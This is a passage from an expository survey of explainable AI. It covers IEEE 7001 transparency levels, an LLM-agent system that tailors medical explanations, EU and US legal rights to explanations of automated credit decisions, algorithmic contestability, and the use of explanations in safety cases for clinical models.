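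Schor and colleagues tested the user levels on designers in late 2021, using a draft that differed little from the final standard. They surveyed 40 people who design or build such systems and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of the first three levels for either a video site's content moderation or a lender's credit scoring. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not. Most understood the levels, but over half thought the levels lacked the detail needed to build anything.

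One interviewee, a product manager in finance, objected that general information about the system would not tell rejected credit applicants how to improve their chances. Level 4, which in the version for robots is a "what would you do if…?" function, comes closest to telling them. But the standard recommends only levels 1 to 3 for users in the credit scenario.

The study measured designers' opinions and did not test whether any level helps users. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* reports an experiment with people that based one condition on IEEE 7001. In that condition, the robot gave more and better information, supported by gestures and signs. Because the researchers combined these changes, the experiment did not test the levels separately. A direct test would give people the same system at different levels and measure their decisions.

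### Writing a separate account for each reader

The highest user level in IEEE 7001 requires an explanation that adapts to the reader. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built a system called XstrAI that adapts explanations of medical predictions for a patient, a clinician or a data scientist. It starts with a fixed record of the person's data, the model's prediction and the SHAP values. Three language-model agents then produce each version:

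1. The Framer plans the order of the factors, the tone and any necessary cautions.
2. The Narrator writes the text from the record and the plan.
3. The Reviewer checks that the text matches the record, preserves each factor's direction and relative size, does not claim to give a diagnosis or a cause, contains no medical advice, and suits the reader. It can send the text back twice.

In one stroke case, the Reviewer rejected the patient version of the explanation because it listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, when both had pushed the model toward a negative one.

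Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on 208 cases from two models, which predicted diabetes with 68 per cent accuracy and stroke with 77 per cent. They compared it with 11 alternatives, some of which wrote one text for everybody, while others used a single prompt that named the audience. Three other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, judged the explanations.

The judges first matched XstrAI's three texts to their audiences and were right every time. This shows that the texts differed, but not that they helped anyone. The judges then ranked the texts from all the systems for each audience. Musicco and colleagues converted the rankings into scores s, which give the probability that a judge prefers system i to system j:

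P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

XstrAI came first for patients and clinicians. For clinicians, it led the next system by 1.71, which corresponds to an 85 per cent chance of winning a comparison between the two. However, the judges agreed much less about the texts for clinicians than about the others, so that result is less reliable. For data scientists, two single-prompt systems did better than XstrAI.

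Fifteen people also rated the texts, five for each audience. The "patients" were people without medical or technical training. They rated their understanding of the factors behind the prediction 4.2 out of 5, the texts' usefulness 3.5 and their trust in them 3.0. The clinicians' ratings were 4.7, 4.3 and 4.1. Each person saw only XstrAI's texts for their own group and made no decision with them, so the ratings cannot show whether a tailored text is better than a general one or whether it helps readers notice a wrong prediction.

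### When tailoring changes the content

Musicco and colleagues also measured how well the texts preserved the SHAP values. Another language model extracted the factors from each text, and the researchers compared the factors' direction and order with the record. A score of 1 means complete agreement. The last column gives the estimated US school grade needed to read the text.

| Text | Direction | Order | Reading grade |
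|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, clinician | 1.00 | 0.99 | 17.1 |
| XstrAI, data scientist | 1.00 | 0.99 | 15.7 |
| XstrAI, patient | 0.70 | 0.79 | 12.1 |
| Single prompt, patient (Gemma) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 10.4 |
| Single prompt, patient (Qwen) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 12.8 |

XstrAI's texts for patients were the least faithful of the five and harder to read than those from one of the single prompts. The score of 0.70 does not mean that the texts reversed 30 per cent of the directions, because some may have been too vague to extract. But patients also cannot tell from a vague text whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction.

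Some of the changes were intentional. XstrAI left out measurements such as blood pressure and moved factors patients could change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.62 places. This makes the text look more useful, but it can mislead. A patient who reads about body mass index first may conclude that it mattered most, or that losing weight would lower the predicted risk. The results of Bilodeau and colleagues demonstrate that SHAP values do not show the effect of such a change. To learn how losing weight would change the model's prediction, a patient needs a counterfactual explanation, and even that would not show the effect on their health.

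Separate texts can also conflict. If the patient in the stroke case had received the rejected version and the doctor a correct one, the patient would believe that high blood pressure had raised the prediction, while the doctor would know that it had lowered it. They might discover the disagreement during a consultation, but a patient who read the text at home would have no reason to suspect it. The problem is worse if a model adapts its explanation during a conversation, as in agentic interpretability, because the person who receives the explanation may be the only one who sees it.

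Tailoring can also turn information into persuasion. Musicco and colleagues asked readers whether the explanation had increased their trust in the AI, and treated higher scores as better. When a third of the diabetes predictions are wrong, an explanation that raises trust in all of them would score well but could do harm. Dhar and colleagues warn that a polished explanation of a loan refusal can make the decision harder to question. They argue that people often receive enough information to comply with a decision but too little to challenge it.

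### One record for several questions

*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes an alternative to separate texts. It starts from the observation that a developer and a regulator can both read a feature attribution carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. Philosophers met the same problem with the theory that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts, since a correct deduction can still fail to answer the question someone asked.

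The proposal is to keep a single record of each decision. Several legitimate questions each get a marked answer based on the same decision, and the record shows where the answers diverge. For the loan applicant with good income, bad debt and a bad record, it might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Where it diverges |
|---|---|---|
| How did each input affect the score, compared with an applicant with all inputs good? | income 0, debt −30, record −30 | Good debt alone would add 20 points, not 30 |
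| What single change would have secured the loan? | good debt or a good record | The attribution does not show that one change is enough |
| What guaranteed the refusal? | bad debt and a bad record together | Income does not matter here, although it gave her 40 points compared with an applicant with all inputs bad |

The first note keeps her from reading the attribution as a promise that paying off her debt will gain her 30 points. If she and the loan officer have the same record, they can also discuss the answers in it without either suspecting that the other was misinformed.

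An explanation that answers several questions is longer and has more concepts. Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slowed readers down more than extra lines did, and most applicants do not need to know what guaranteed the refusal. A lender could therefore show an applicant the answer to her question first and let her open the other answers.

XstrAI already meets part of this requirement, because its three texts come from one record. But SHAP values are the only kind of explanation in that record, so the texts all answer the same question and differ only in wording, order and detail. Adding other kinds of answer and letting every reader see the record could improve XstrAI. Tailoring would then make an answer easier to read without hiding how it differs from the others.

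### The costs of disclosure

A more detailed explanation can reveal private information, make the model easier to copy or help people game the system. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with security and privacy, and recommend assessing these risks before choosing a level of transparency.

Gaming is harmful when people can improve their score without improving what it is supposed to measure, as when applicants in Lipton's example ask for higher credit limits. Other changes are what the system's owner wants. One designer whom Schor and colleagues interviewed thought that explaining an insurer's criteria in advance could lead people to lie, but that a video maker who knew a site's criteria could make a different video. These examples show how gaming could happen, but not how common it is. They also suggest a remedy, which is to freely disclose the inputs that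 people can change only by doing what the system is meant to encourage.

Explanations can reveal information about the person concerned or other people. Winfield and colleagues imagine a robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes, and note that some explanations of its behaviour might expose personal details about the child who owns it. Explanations that use similar past cases carry a more direct risk. If an insurer justifies a premium by describing a 43-year-old customer on the same street with two recent claims, the reader may recognise a neighbour. Organisations studied by Bhatt and colleagues gave the same concern as a reason for keeping explanations internal.

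How much an explanation helps someone copy a model depends on the model. Suppose a lender uses a linear score with d inputs:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d

A competitor who sees only the scores needs d + 1 well-chosen applications to work out all the weights and the constant b. If the lender also reports the gradient, which for this model is the list of weights, one application is enough, so with 30 inputs the number falls from 31 to one. A neural network is harder to copy this way because its gradient changes from case to case. The calculation does not show that competitors actually copy models. It also does not justify withholding every kind of explanation, since one counterfactual reveals much less about the linear score than a full list of weights.

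All three drawbacks depend on who receives the explanation. An investigator with a duty of confidentiality can examine a complete log without publishing personal data or helping a competitor. This is a stronger reason for varying the detail by audience than the assumption that ordinary people could not understand more.

### Who decides what each audience receives

The organisation that builds or uses a system usually chooses its explanations, and it often has an interest in the result. As the loan rule showed, a lender could choose a reference that hides why it refused the applicant. A designer in the study by Schor and colleagues imagined a malicious engineer who had three or four true reasons for refusing a loan and chose the most offensive. A lender that wanted to avoid complaints would more likely choose the reason hardest to dispute.

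An audience can also be poorly served without anyone intending it. Dhar and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to predict which heart patients will return within 30 days. It makes the doctor the audience and, because its budget is small, chooses a bar chart of SHAP values. The patient gets no explanation. The chart may show that earlier hospital stays raised the prediction, but not that those stays might reflect poverty or poor access to medicine. In the survey by Schor and colleagues, 24 of the 40 designers cited lack of time as an obstacle to providing the IEEE levels, and 18 cited conflicting priorities. Three participants doubted whether making systems transparent to users was part of their job.

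Some of the surveyed designers recommended working with users to find out what they want to know. This is an improvement, but people cannot ask about facts they do not know exist. They may also prefer explanations that do not serve them well. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants tended to do worse with the designs they liked more.

Someone independent of the lender could instead decide in advance which questions the lender must answer and which reference it must use. An auditor with access to the full records could then check a sample of the explanations that applicants received. IEEE 7001 only partly helps, because it specifies features such as a log or an explanation on request but lets the designer choose the level of transparency. A stricter rule could require the lender to tell a refused applicant every change that would have secured the loan by itself. The lender could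 not then tell her to repair her payment record, which might take years, without also telling her that paying off the debt would be enough.

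## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

Courts and legislators already limit companies' freedom to choose what explanation to give. The leading EU ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a woman could not get a phone contract and wanted to know why.

### A refused phone contract

A phone operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate CK as not creditworthy enough.

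The agency told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It claimed that trade secrecy exempted it from saying more. In October 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled that CK could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency disclosed nothing further, but the Vienna city authorities, who were supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that it had done enough.

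CK then took the city to court. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's explanation was false as well as short. The agency had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert advised the court that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

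The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires when it gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from giving an explanation.

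The Court added that the Vienna court could find it enough for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This amounts to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not specify which changes the agency should describe, or how many, so the agency could still choose.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, the agency had to explain the difference. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, so CK might be unable to check for herself whether a new explanation was true.

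A data protection authority or a court may be able to check the explanation. A company that wants to withhold information because it is a trade secret or contains other people's data must now give it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make companies aware of the right.

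### Three European rights

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) compares the GDPR right with two newer ones, one in the AI Act and the other in the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | a decision by automated processing alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | a credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | a decision that uses the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
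| Who must explain | the controller, which decides why and how to process the data | the lender | the deployer |
| What they must explain | the logic involved, its significance and its likely consequences | the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

A company could seemingly avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an employee sign off each one. The Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then owes the explanation, even though the lender refused the contract.

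The directive applies more broadly. A loan officer who treats an automated score as one consideration among several is still using automated processing, so the applicant can ask for an explanation, give her own view and request a review. When an automated decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, the GDPR similarly lets that person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

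Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the directive replaces it in consumer credit. Article 86 remains useful elsewhere, for example when a manager rejects a job applicant partly because of a ranking system. The applicant can ask what part the ranking played. The manager may have rejected everybody below a certain rank or merely glanced at the list, and a feature attribution cannot show which, because it describes only the model.

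None of the three provisions specifies a method of explanation or a reference for comparison. Before the 2025 judgment, courts disagreed on whether the explanation had to concern the individual case. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian federal court accepted the overall weights a system gave its factors as an explanation, while the Court of Justice's adviser in the SCHUFA case wanted both those weights and the reasons for the particular result.

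### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has the same duty to explain whatever technology it uses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, the lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she did not reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, there is no limit on the number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

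The commentary also suggests two ways to select the reasons, though it allows others. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants, and name the factors on which she falls furthest short. For the refused loan applicant, both methods identify debt and payment record as the reasons, so the lender could not use either one to report only her good income.

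US applicants can get a lender's reasons without first finding out whether it used an automated system. But the lender does not have to say how a factor counted against them or what change would have led to a different decision. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that they could not use a model too complex for them to give specific reasons, and in 2023 it told them not to rely on a standard checklist if the real reason was not on it. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons.

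### When a decision is wrong

Recourse assumes that the decision was right, while contesting a decision requires evidence that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that researchers have neglected contestability because they have not defined what makes a decision wrong. They propose two standards of correctness and compare the actual decision with each:

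normatively correct: d*(i) = y(i)

epistemically correct: d(x) = 1 if P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

actual: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

For a loan, 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. The value y(i) is 1 if person i would repay, so a normatively correct decision gives loans to exactly those who would. Nobody knows this in advance, so the lender relies on details about the applicant, x, and accepts some risk. It approves people whose probability of repaying is above a threshold τ. A decision is epistemically correct if it applies that threshold to the true probability for people with the applicant's true details. The actual decision uses the model's estimate, p̂, and the details on file, x̃, either of which can be wrong.

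Suppose a lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment. If 90 per cent of people with one applicant's details repay, but the model estimates 70 per cent and the lender refuses her, the refusal is epistemically incorrect. If only 60 per cent of people with another applicant's details repay, the lender is epistemically correct to refuse him, even if he would have repaid.

"Correct" here means correct by the lender's own standards, which may be unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this definition because people settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender that will not change its standards may still accept that it has misapplied them.

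They distinguish four levels at which something can be wrong:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | the lender misjudged whether this person would repay | relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | the decision is not the one that this person's true details warrant | wrong entries, or disagreement between equally good models |
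| Somewhere contestability | the model makes a wrong decision about some similar case | a counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | the model's estimate is wrong for some similar case | a LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

"Similar" means within a chosen distance ε of the details on file. Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse this decision. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a mistake in a similar case is weak evidence of one in the disputed case.

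### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Many legal scholars have hoped that people could expose errors by comparing explanations with common sense. For example, something seems wrong if an explanation implies that requesting a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that something is wrong in such a case, but show that the decision may still be correct.

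Their proof uses a single input x between 0 and 1, which is also the true probability of repaying. The lender should therefore approve everyone above 0.5. The model's estimate is wrong:

p̂(x) = 2x if x < 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

This estimate rises to 1 in the middle and then falls, so the model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Two cases count as similar if they are within 0.1 of each other.

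A model refuses a loan to an applicant at 0.2. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan at 0.26, and she objects that such similar people should receive the same decision. She is right about that, but both should have been refused. The model was wrong to approve the person at 0.26, and correcting that mistake would not help her.

For someone at 0.6, LIME shows that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. This reveals that the estimates near 0.6 are inaccurate, but every decision there is right because the model's estimate and the true probability both support approval.

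An anchor may conflict with a person's idea of a sufficient reason. Here the anchor is that the model approves everyone whose x is between 0.25 and 0.75, but an x below 0.5 is in fact a good reason to refuse. The conflict shows that the model is wrong to approve someone at 0.49, but someone at 0.55 still deserves the loan.

In all three examples, the explanation is accurate and the person's rule of thumb is right, but in practice either may be wrong. A 17-year-old may complain that the lender would have approved her at 18, but the law may have good reason to treat the two ages differently.

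These examples show that a correct decision can have an odd explanation, but not how often this happens. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from real data on 1,000 German credit applicants. A deep decision tree refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved him had he asked for 1,382. The tree was right only 68 per cent of the time. Approving everyone would have done slightly better, since 70 per cent of the applicants were good risks. The strange explanation was a good reason to distrust the tree, but it did not establish whether this applicant would repay.

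### Evidence that can reverse a decision

The simplest evidence is a wrong entry in the applicant's file. Suppose the refused loan applicant is rated good on income and bad on debt, and her payment record is rated bad only because the lender's file wrongly lists a missed payment. Her score is 40, but correcting the record raises it to the threshold of 60.

If she can prove that she made the payment, the lender has to approve the loan or admit that it does not trust its own rule. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule makes epistemically correct decisions when it has the right data, and the right data lead to a different decision, then the actual decision was epistemically incorrect. With the stricter lender, correcting the same error would not be enough.

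To discover such an error, the applicant has to learn what is in her file. A counterfactual explanation may not help, because the lender could mention only that good debt would have been enough. A sufficient reason always helps when correcting one entry alone would reverse the decision, as it would here. Every sufficient reason must then include that entry, because otherwise the listed facts would not guarantee the decision. Here the reason is bad debt and a bad record, and she knows that her record should be good. A US notice that named her payment record would also alert her, though sending her the file would be simpler still.

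Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if access", which lets people see their data and try a limited number of other values in the model. The applicant could then confirm that the false entry made the difference before she spent time proving it was false.

Another kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make some choices for no strong reason, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but treat an individual differently. If the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

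P(the decision is epistemically incorrect) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

The probability refers to a model picked at random from the equally good ones. Of 100 such models, 60 might refuse a loan applicant and 40 approve her. The 60 are wrong if she deserves the loan, and the 40 are wrong if she does not, so a randomly picked model has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

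This is strong evidence that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice, but weaker evidence that the lender should have approved the loan. The bound can never exceed 50 per cent, and a lender could reply that most of the models agree with its decision. A human review would be more reasonable than automatic approval. Agreement among the models does not prove that the decision is right either, because they may all have learned from the same unrepresentative data.

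The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which concerns facts the model does not consider. Suppose the applicant did miss a payment, but only because her bank's computers had failed that day. The loan rule has no input for this, but a loan officer could take it into account, just as a professor might withdraw an accusation of cheating after seeing a student's early drafts.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that, with ideal probability estimates, using more information does not increase the average number of normatively incorrect decisions a lender makes. Their proof works only for a threshold of 50 per cent. A lender with a threshold of 80 per cent might estimate that every applicant has an 85 per cent chance of repaying. It approves them all, and 15 per cent of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then divides the applicants into two equal groups, with chances of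 95 and 75 per cent. The lender now refuses the second group, most of whom would have repaid, and 40 per cent of its decisions are wrong.

The lender still benefits from the new information by its own standards. Its threshold of 80 per cent means that it considers a default four times as bad as refusing a good customer, and with that weighting its average loss falls from 0.60 to 0.475. The result supports considering new evidence, but doing so does not guarantee fewer unjustified refusals.

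Judging what the new evidence is worth also takes work, because the lender has no model that includes it. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as the cost of training many models and the risk that queries reveal company secrets. They reply that perhaps a company should not automate its decisions if it cannot support people who want to contest them.

They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such evidence. Article 22 includes the right to express a point of view, which could cover new facts, and the regulation's preamble calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. The argument is strongest for access to one's own data, because the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in CK's case that the general right of access lets people check that their data are correct. The Court's remark about varying the data is compatible with what-if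 access but does not require it, and the Court did not discuss comparing several models.

### Using counterfactuals to contest a decision

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are less dismissive of counterfactual explanations, partly because they set a lower standard. Freiesleben and colleagues wanted evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only that it show a serious possibility of error and so trigger a review. By this standard, the German applicant who needed to ask for a larger loan would have a good case for a review, even though he could not yet show that the lender should have approved the loan.

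They also consider unlawful reasons, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. If an employer would have interviewed a rejected job applicant had he been white, with everything else unchanged, the applicant has a reason to challenge the rejection even if the system predicts job performance accurately. This is true whether or not more experience would also have got him an interview.

A counterfactual chosen for recourse is therefore unlikely to help someone contest a decision. It should name something the person can change, such as income or experience, whereas an explanation that reveals discrimination usually has to name something she cannot easily change, such as race, sex or age. Methods that search for the smallest change may miss that factor. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any change that would have reversed the decision, not only the smallest.

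There may be many changes to check. A system might favour white men but treat white women, black men and black women alike, so its decision about a black woman would change only if both her race and sex were changed. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Sometimes the person also needs outside knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient but would not have done so if he ate animal products. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern may be sound in general, but this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. The counterfactual helps him argue that he is an exception only if he understands how iron connects his diet, his disorder and the prediction.

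Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient tool for catching errors in the data. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its file wrongly shows a debt-to-income ratio that is too high. The applicant would notice the mistake if the bank told her the ratio she needed, but it might tell her about a different factor. They recommend that the bank instead confirm the data with her, correct any error and run the assessment again.

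Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. The applicant could then test the reasons she suspected, and the company would have less opportunity to select harmless ones. Limiting the number of questions protects private data and makes the model harder to copy. Case workers would be expensive, and the proposal has not yet been tested in practice. Huang and Grote do not claim that it is the only solution, but they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap alternative that works without this kind of help.

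### A technical account and a legal justification

Górski argues that an applicant is owed more than a clear account of how a model produced its output. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts and the relevant law and connect them in an argument that the parties can challenge, but nobody expects the judge to describe which neurons fired or which passing thoughts led to the verdict.

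Górski compares a credit score to the opinion of an expert witness. A Polish court may follow an expert, but it cannot justify its judgment just by saying that the expert had decided. In his view, a lender should likewise not be able to rely on the score alone, and should state the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and why these support a refusal.

Such a justification would identify the payment the loan applicant supposedly missed and the lending condition that made it important. She could then produce a receipt. A feature attribution of −30 for her payment record would show her that the record mattered, but not which payment to dispute.

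A justification must also respect legal limits on what a lender may consider. Article 18(3) of the consumer credit directive requires relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If a model relied on information about an applicant's online friends, a perfectly faithful attribution would reveal this, but the lender would still have to explain why it was entitled to use that information.

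Górski calls technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction" because a company can comply on paper without giving people anything they can use. He reports that lawyers who saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP were unsure how to interpret it. Their reaction is weaker evidence about loan applicants, who might get a better-written version, but it fits the Court's view that a formula does not count as an explanation.

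A lender's justification for refusing a loan, by contrast, could be lawful and convincing even if the model had rejected the application for another reason. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the technical explanation, supported by logical rules that express experts' knowledge. He recognises that these models can invent facts. They can also produce a plausible argument for almost any decision, so checking justifications against the model that made the decision becomes more important as they become easier to write.

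Górski's broad reading of the right to explanation includes both a technical account and a legal justification. The technical account can show that the model used something the lender did not mention, and the legal justification can be challenged on its facts and its law. The judgment in CK's case clearly supports a right to the technical account, since the agency must explain what it actually did. It gives less support to a right to the legal justification, because the Court did not require the agency to defend its choice of factors.

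### The case for keeping these rights

Some philosophers would give up on explaining individual decisions. According to Huang and Grote, they object that explanations take a lot of resources, that people often lack the knowledge to interpret them, and that institutions do not always explain human decisions in such detail. Grote himself, writing with another colleague in 2025, argued that independent bodies should establish whether a model is safe, much as they do for medicines.

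That would be a better way to find out whether a model works for most people, but it would not replace the right to contest a decision. An independent body could correctly conclude that the lender's rule was accurate and lawful, and the applicant would still have no loan because her record wrongly shows a missed payment. She is the person most likely to know about the error. Huang and Grote add that the alternatives remove people's agency, since somebody else would decide whether the system was good enough and the applicant could do nothing about her own case.

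The comparison with human decisions also supports these rights. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relied on opaque risk assessments that contributed to discrimination against families, and the officials could offer no further reason. A family can at least question an official who makes a decision personally, but needs another way to find out what went wrong when the official knows only the computer's answer.

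CK's case shows that the right is valuable but hard to use. Her challenge revealed that the score the agency had sent her did not match the assessment that led to her being refused the contract. But the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had first decided in her favour, and the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. Companies could spare many of them the trouble by attaching the data they had used to every refusal and rerunning the assessment when someone proved an entry wrong.

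## Explanations as evidence for safety assurance and supervision

An applicant refused a loan may find the error in her own file, but she cannot judge whether the lender should use the system at all. An assessor has to decide that before release, and a supervisor has to keep checking it afterwards. In industries where a fault can kill people, engineers usually present the argument for a system's safety as a safety case. They start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, divide it into smaller claims, and support each one with evidence such as test results.

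Machine learning makes these arguments harder to build. As McDermid, Jia and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021), engineers who write safety-critical software define the key requirements first, refine them at each stage and verify that the system meets them. Developers of a machine-learning model instead train it, measure its performance and adjust it until they are satisfied. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) identifies the lack of a clear specification as a reason established assurance methods are difficult to apply. An assessor cannot check the model against a description of what it should do in every case, because nobody has written one. Explanations are attractive because they seem to show how the model decides.

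### A safety case for a clinical model

McDermid and colleagues use the example of a neural network that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. They trained it on 1,839 hospital admissions, tuned it on 229 and tested it on 231. A short, invented safety case for such a model might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model is acceptably safe for advising intensive-care doctors at this hospital on when to take a patient off a ventilator | claims 1 to 5 |
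| 1. It rarely makes dangerous errors | tests on patients outside the training data |
| 2. The test patients resemble the hospital's future patients | a comparison of their ages, illnesses and equipment |
| 3. It bases its predictions on clinically relevant measurements | feature attributions reviewed by doctors |
| 4. The attributions are faithful to the model | experiments that change inputs and measure the effect |
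| 5. Doctors notice when its advice is wrong | an experiment that includes wrong advice |

The explanation serves as evidence for claim 3, which has no support unless claim 4 is also true. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* builds a partial safety argument for a model of this kind, using feature attributions and counterfactual explanations as evidence. It adds a separate claim that the explanation method is reasonable, and concludes that explanations alone cannot assure safety.

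McDermid and colleagues show what claim 3 can add to test results. They trained two types of neural network for the task, with similar accuracies of 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. They then calculated feature attributions with DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input. The first network gave more weight to things a doctor would normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode. Its attributions for age, gender and ethnicity were near zero, while age and gender mattered more in the second network.

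The attribution does not establish that the first network ignores ethnicity. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a zero from Integrated Gradients does not show that a model is insensitive to an input, and DeepLIFT usually gives similar results. A regulator can check by changing each test patient's recorded ethnicity and running the network again. If none of the 231 recommendations changes, she can be 95 per cent confident that the change would affect fewer than 1.3 per cent of similar patients, because (1 − 0.013)²³¹ is about 0.05. Other inputs could still carry the same information, and McDermid and colleagues warn that removing a protected characteristic from a model rarely removes the risk of bias.

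A rough calculation shows how much depends on claim 4. Suppose that one in five models like this relies on a misleading shortcut. A faithful explanation would reveal nine in ten of the shortcuts and raise a false alarm about one in ten sound models. An unfaithful explanation would look reassuring nine times in ten, whether or not the model relies on a shortcut. If the assessor sees a reassuring explanation and knows it is faithful, the probability of a shortcut falls from 20 per cent to just under 3 per cent. If there is only an even chance that the explanation is faithful, the probability falls to 12 per cent. If the assessor knows it is unfaithful, the probability stays at 20 per cent.

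### Before release, in operation and after an incident

McDermid and colleagues recommend explaining the whole model and the data used to develop it before release. A regulator may need to know, for example, whether the training data for a self-driving car cover every type of road junction in the country. A doctor who uses a system needs a general understanding of it and, when she has to act on a prediction, the reasons for that prediction.

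The attributions for the ventilator model took one or two minutes to produce on a modest computer, which is fast enough for a decision about the next hour but far too slow for a driver who has to take the wheel. McDermid and colleagues also doubt that drivers would find explanations useful during a journey. They suggest that developers might justifiably choose a more powerful model for a car if investigators could still explain its behaviour after a crash.

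Explanations can also help a hospital keep a safety case up to date. Suppose the hospital buys new machines and, as a result, the ventilator model begins to rely heavily on a setting that hardly varied in its training data. Staff could see from the attributions that claim 2 no longer holds before they have enough patient outcomes to measure a fall in accuracy. McDermid and colleagues call a safety case revised in this way "dynamic".

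After an incident, the investigator has to explain one prediction and find out whether the fault is more general. If a doctor following a model's advice took a patient off the ventilator too early because a sensor had failed, the investigator could enter the correct reading and rerun the model. A different recommendation would show that the faulty reading had affected the advice. If the recommendation stayed the same, she would look for the same error in similar patients. To do this, she needs the original inputs and the exact model version, which is why the higher levels of IEEE 7001 require detailed logs.

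McDermid and colleagues stress that these methods describe a model's behaviour but cannot justify it. The developer of a self-driving car may let it brake more often for pedestrians who aren't there so that it detects more real ones. An attribution can show which part of the image made the car brake, but only the developer can explain why the company considers this trade-off acceptable. The safety case therefore has to include the reasons for the decisions people made during development.

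### Whether good test results are enough

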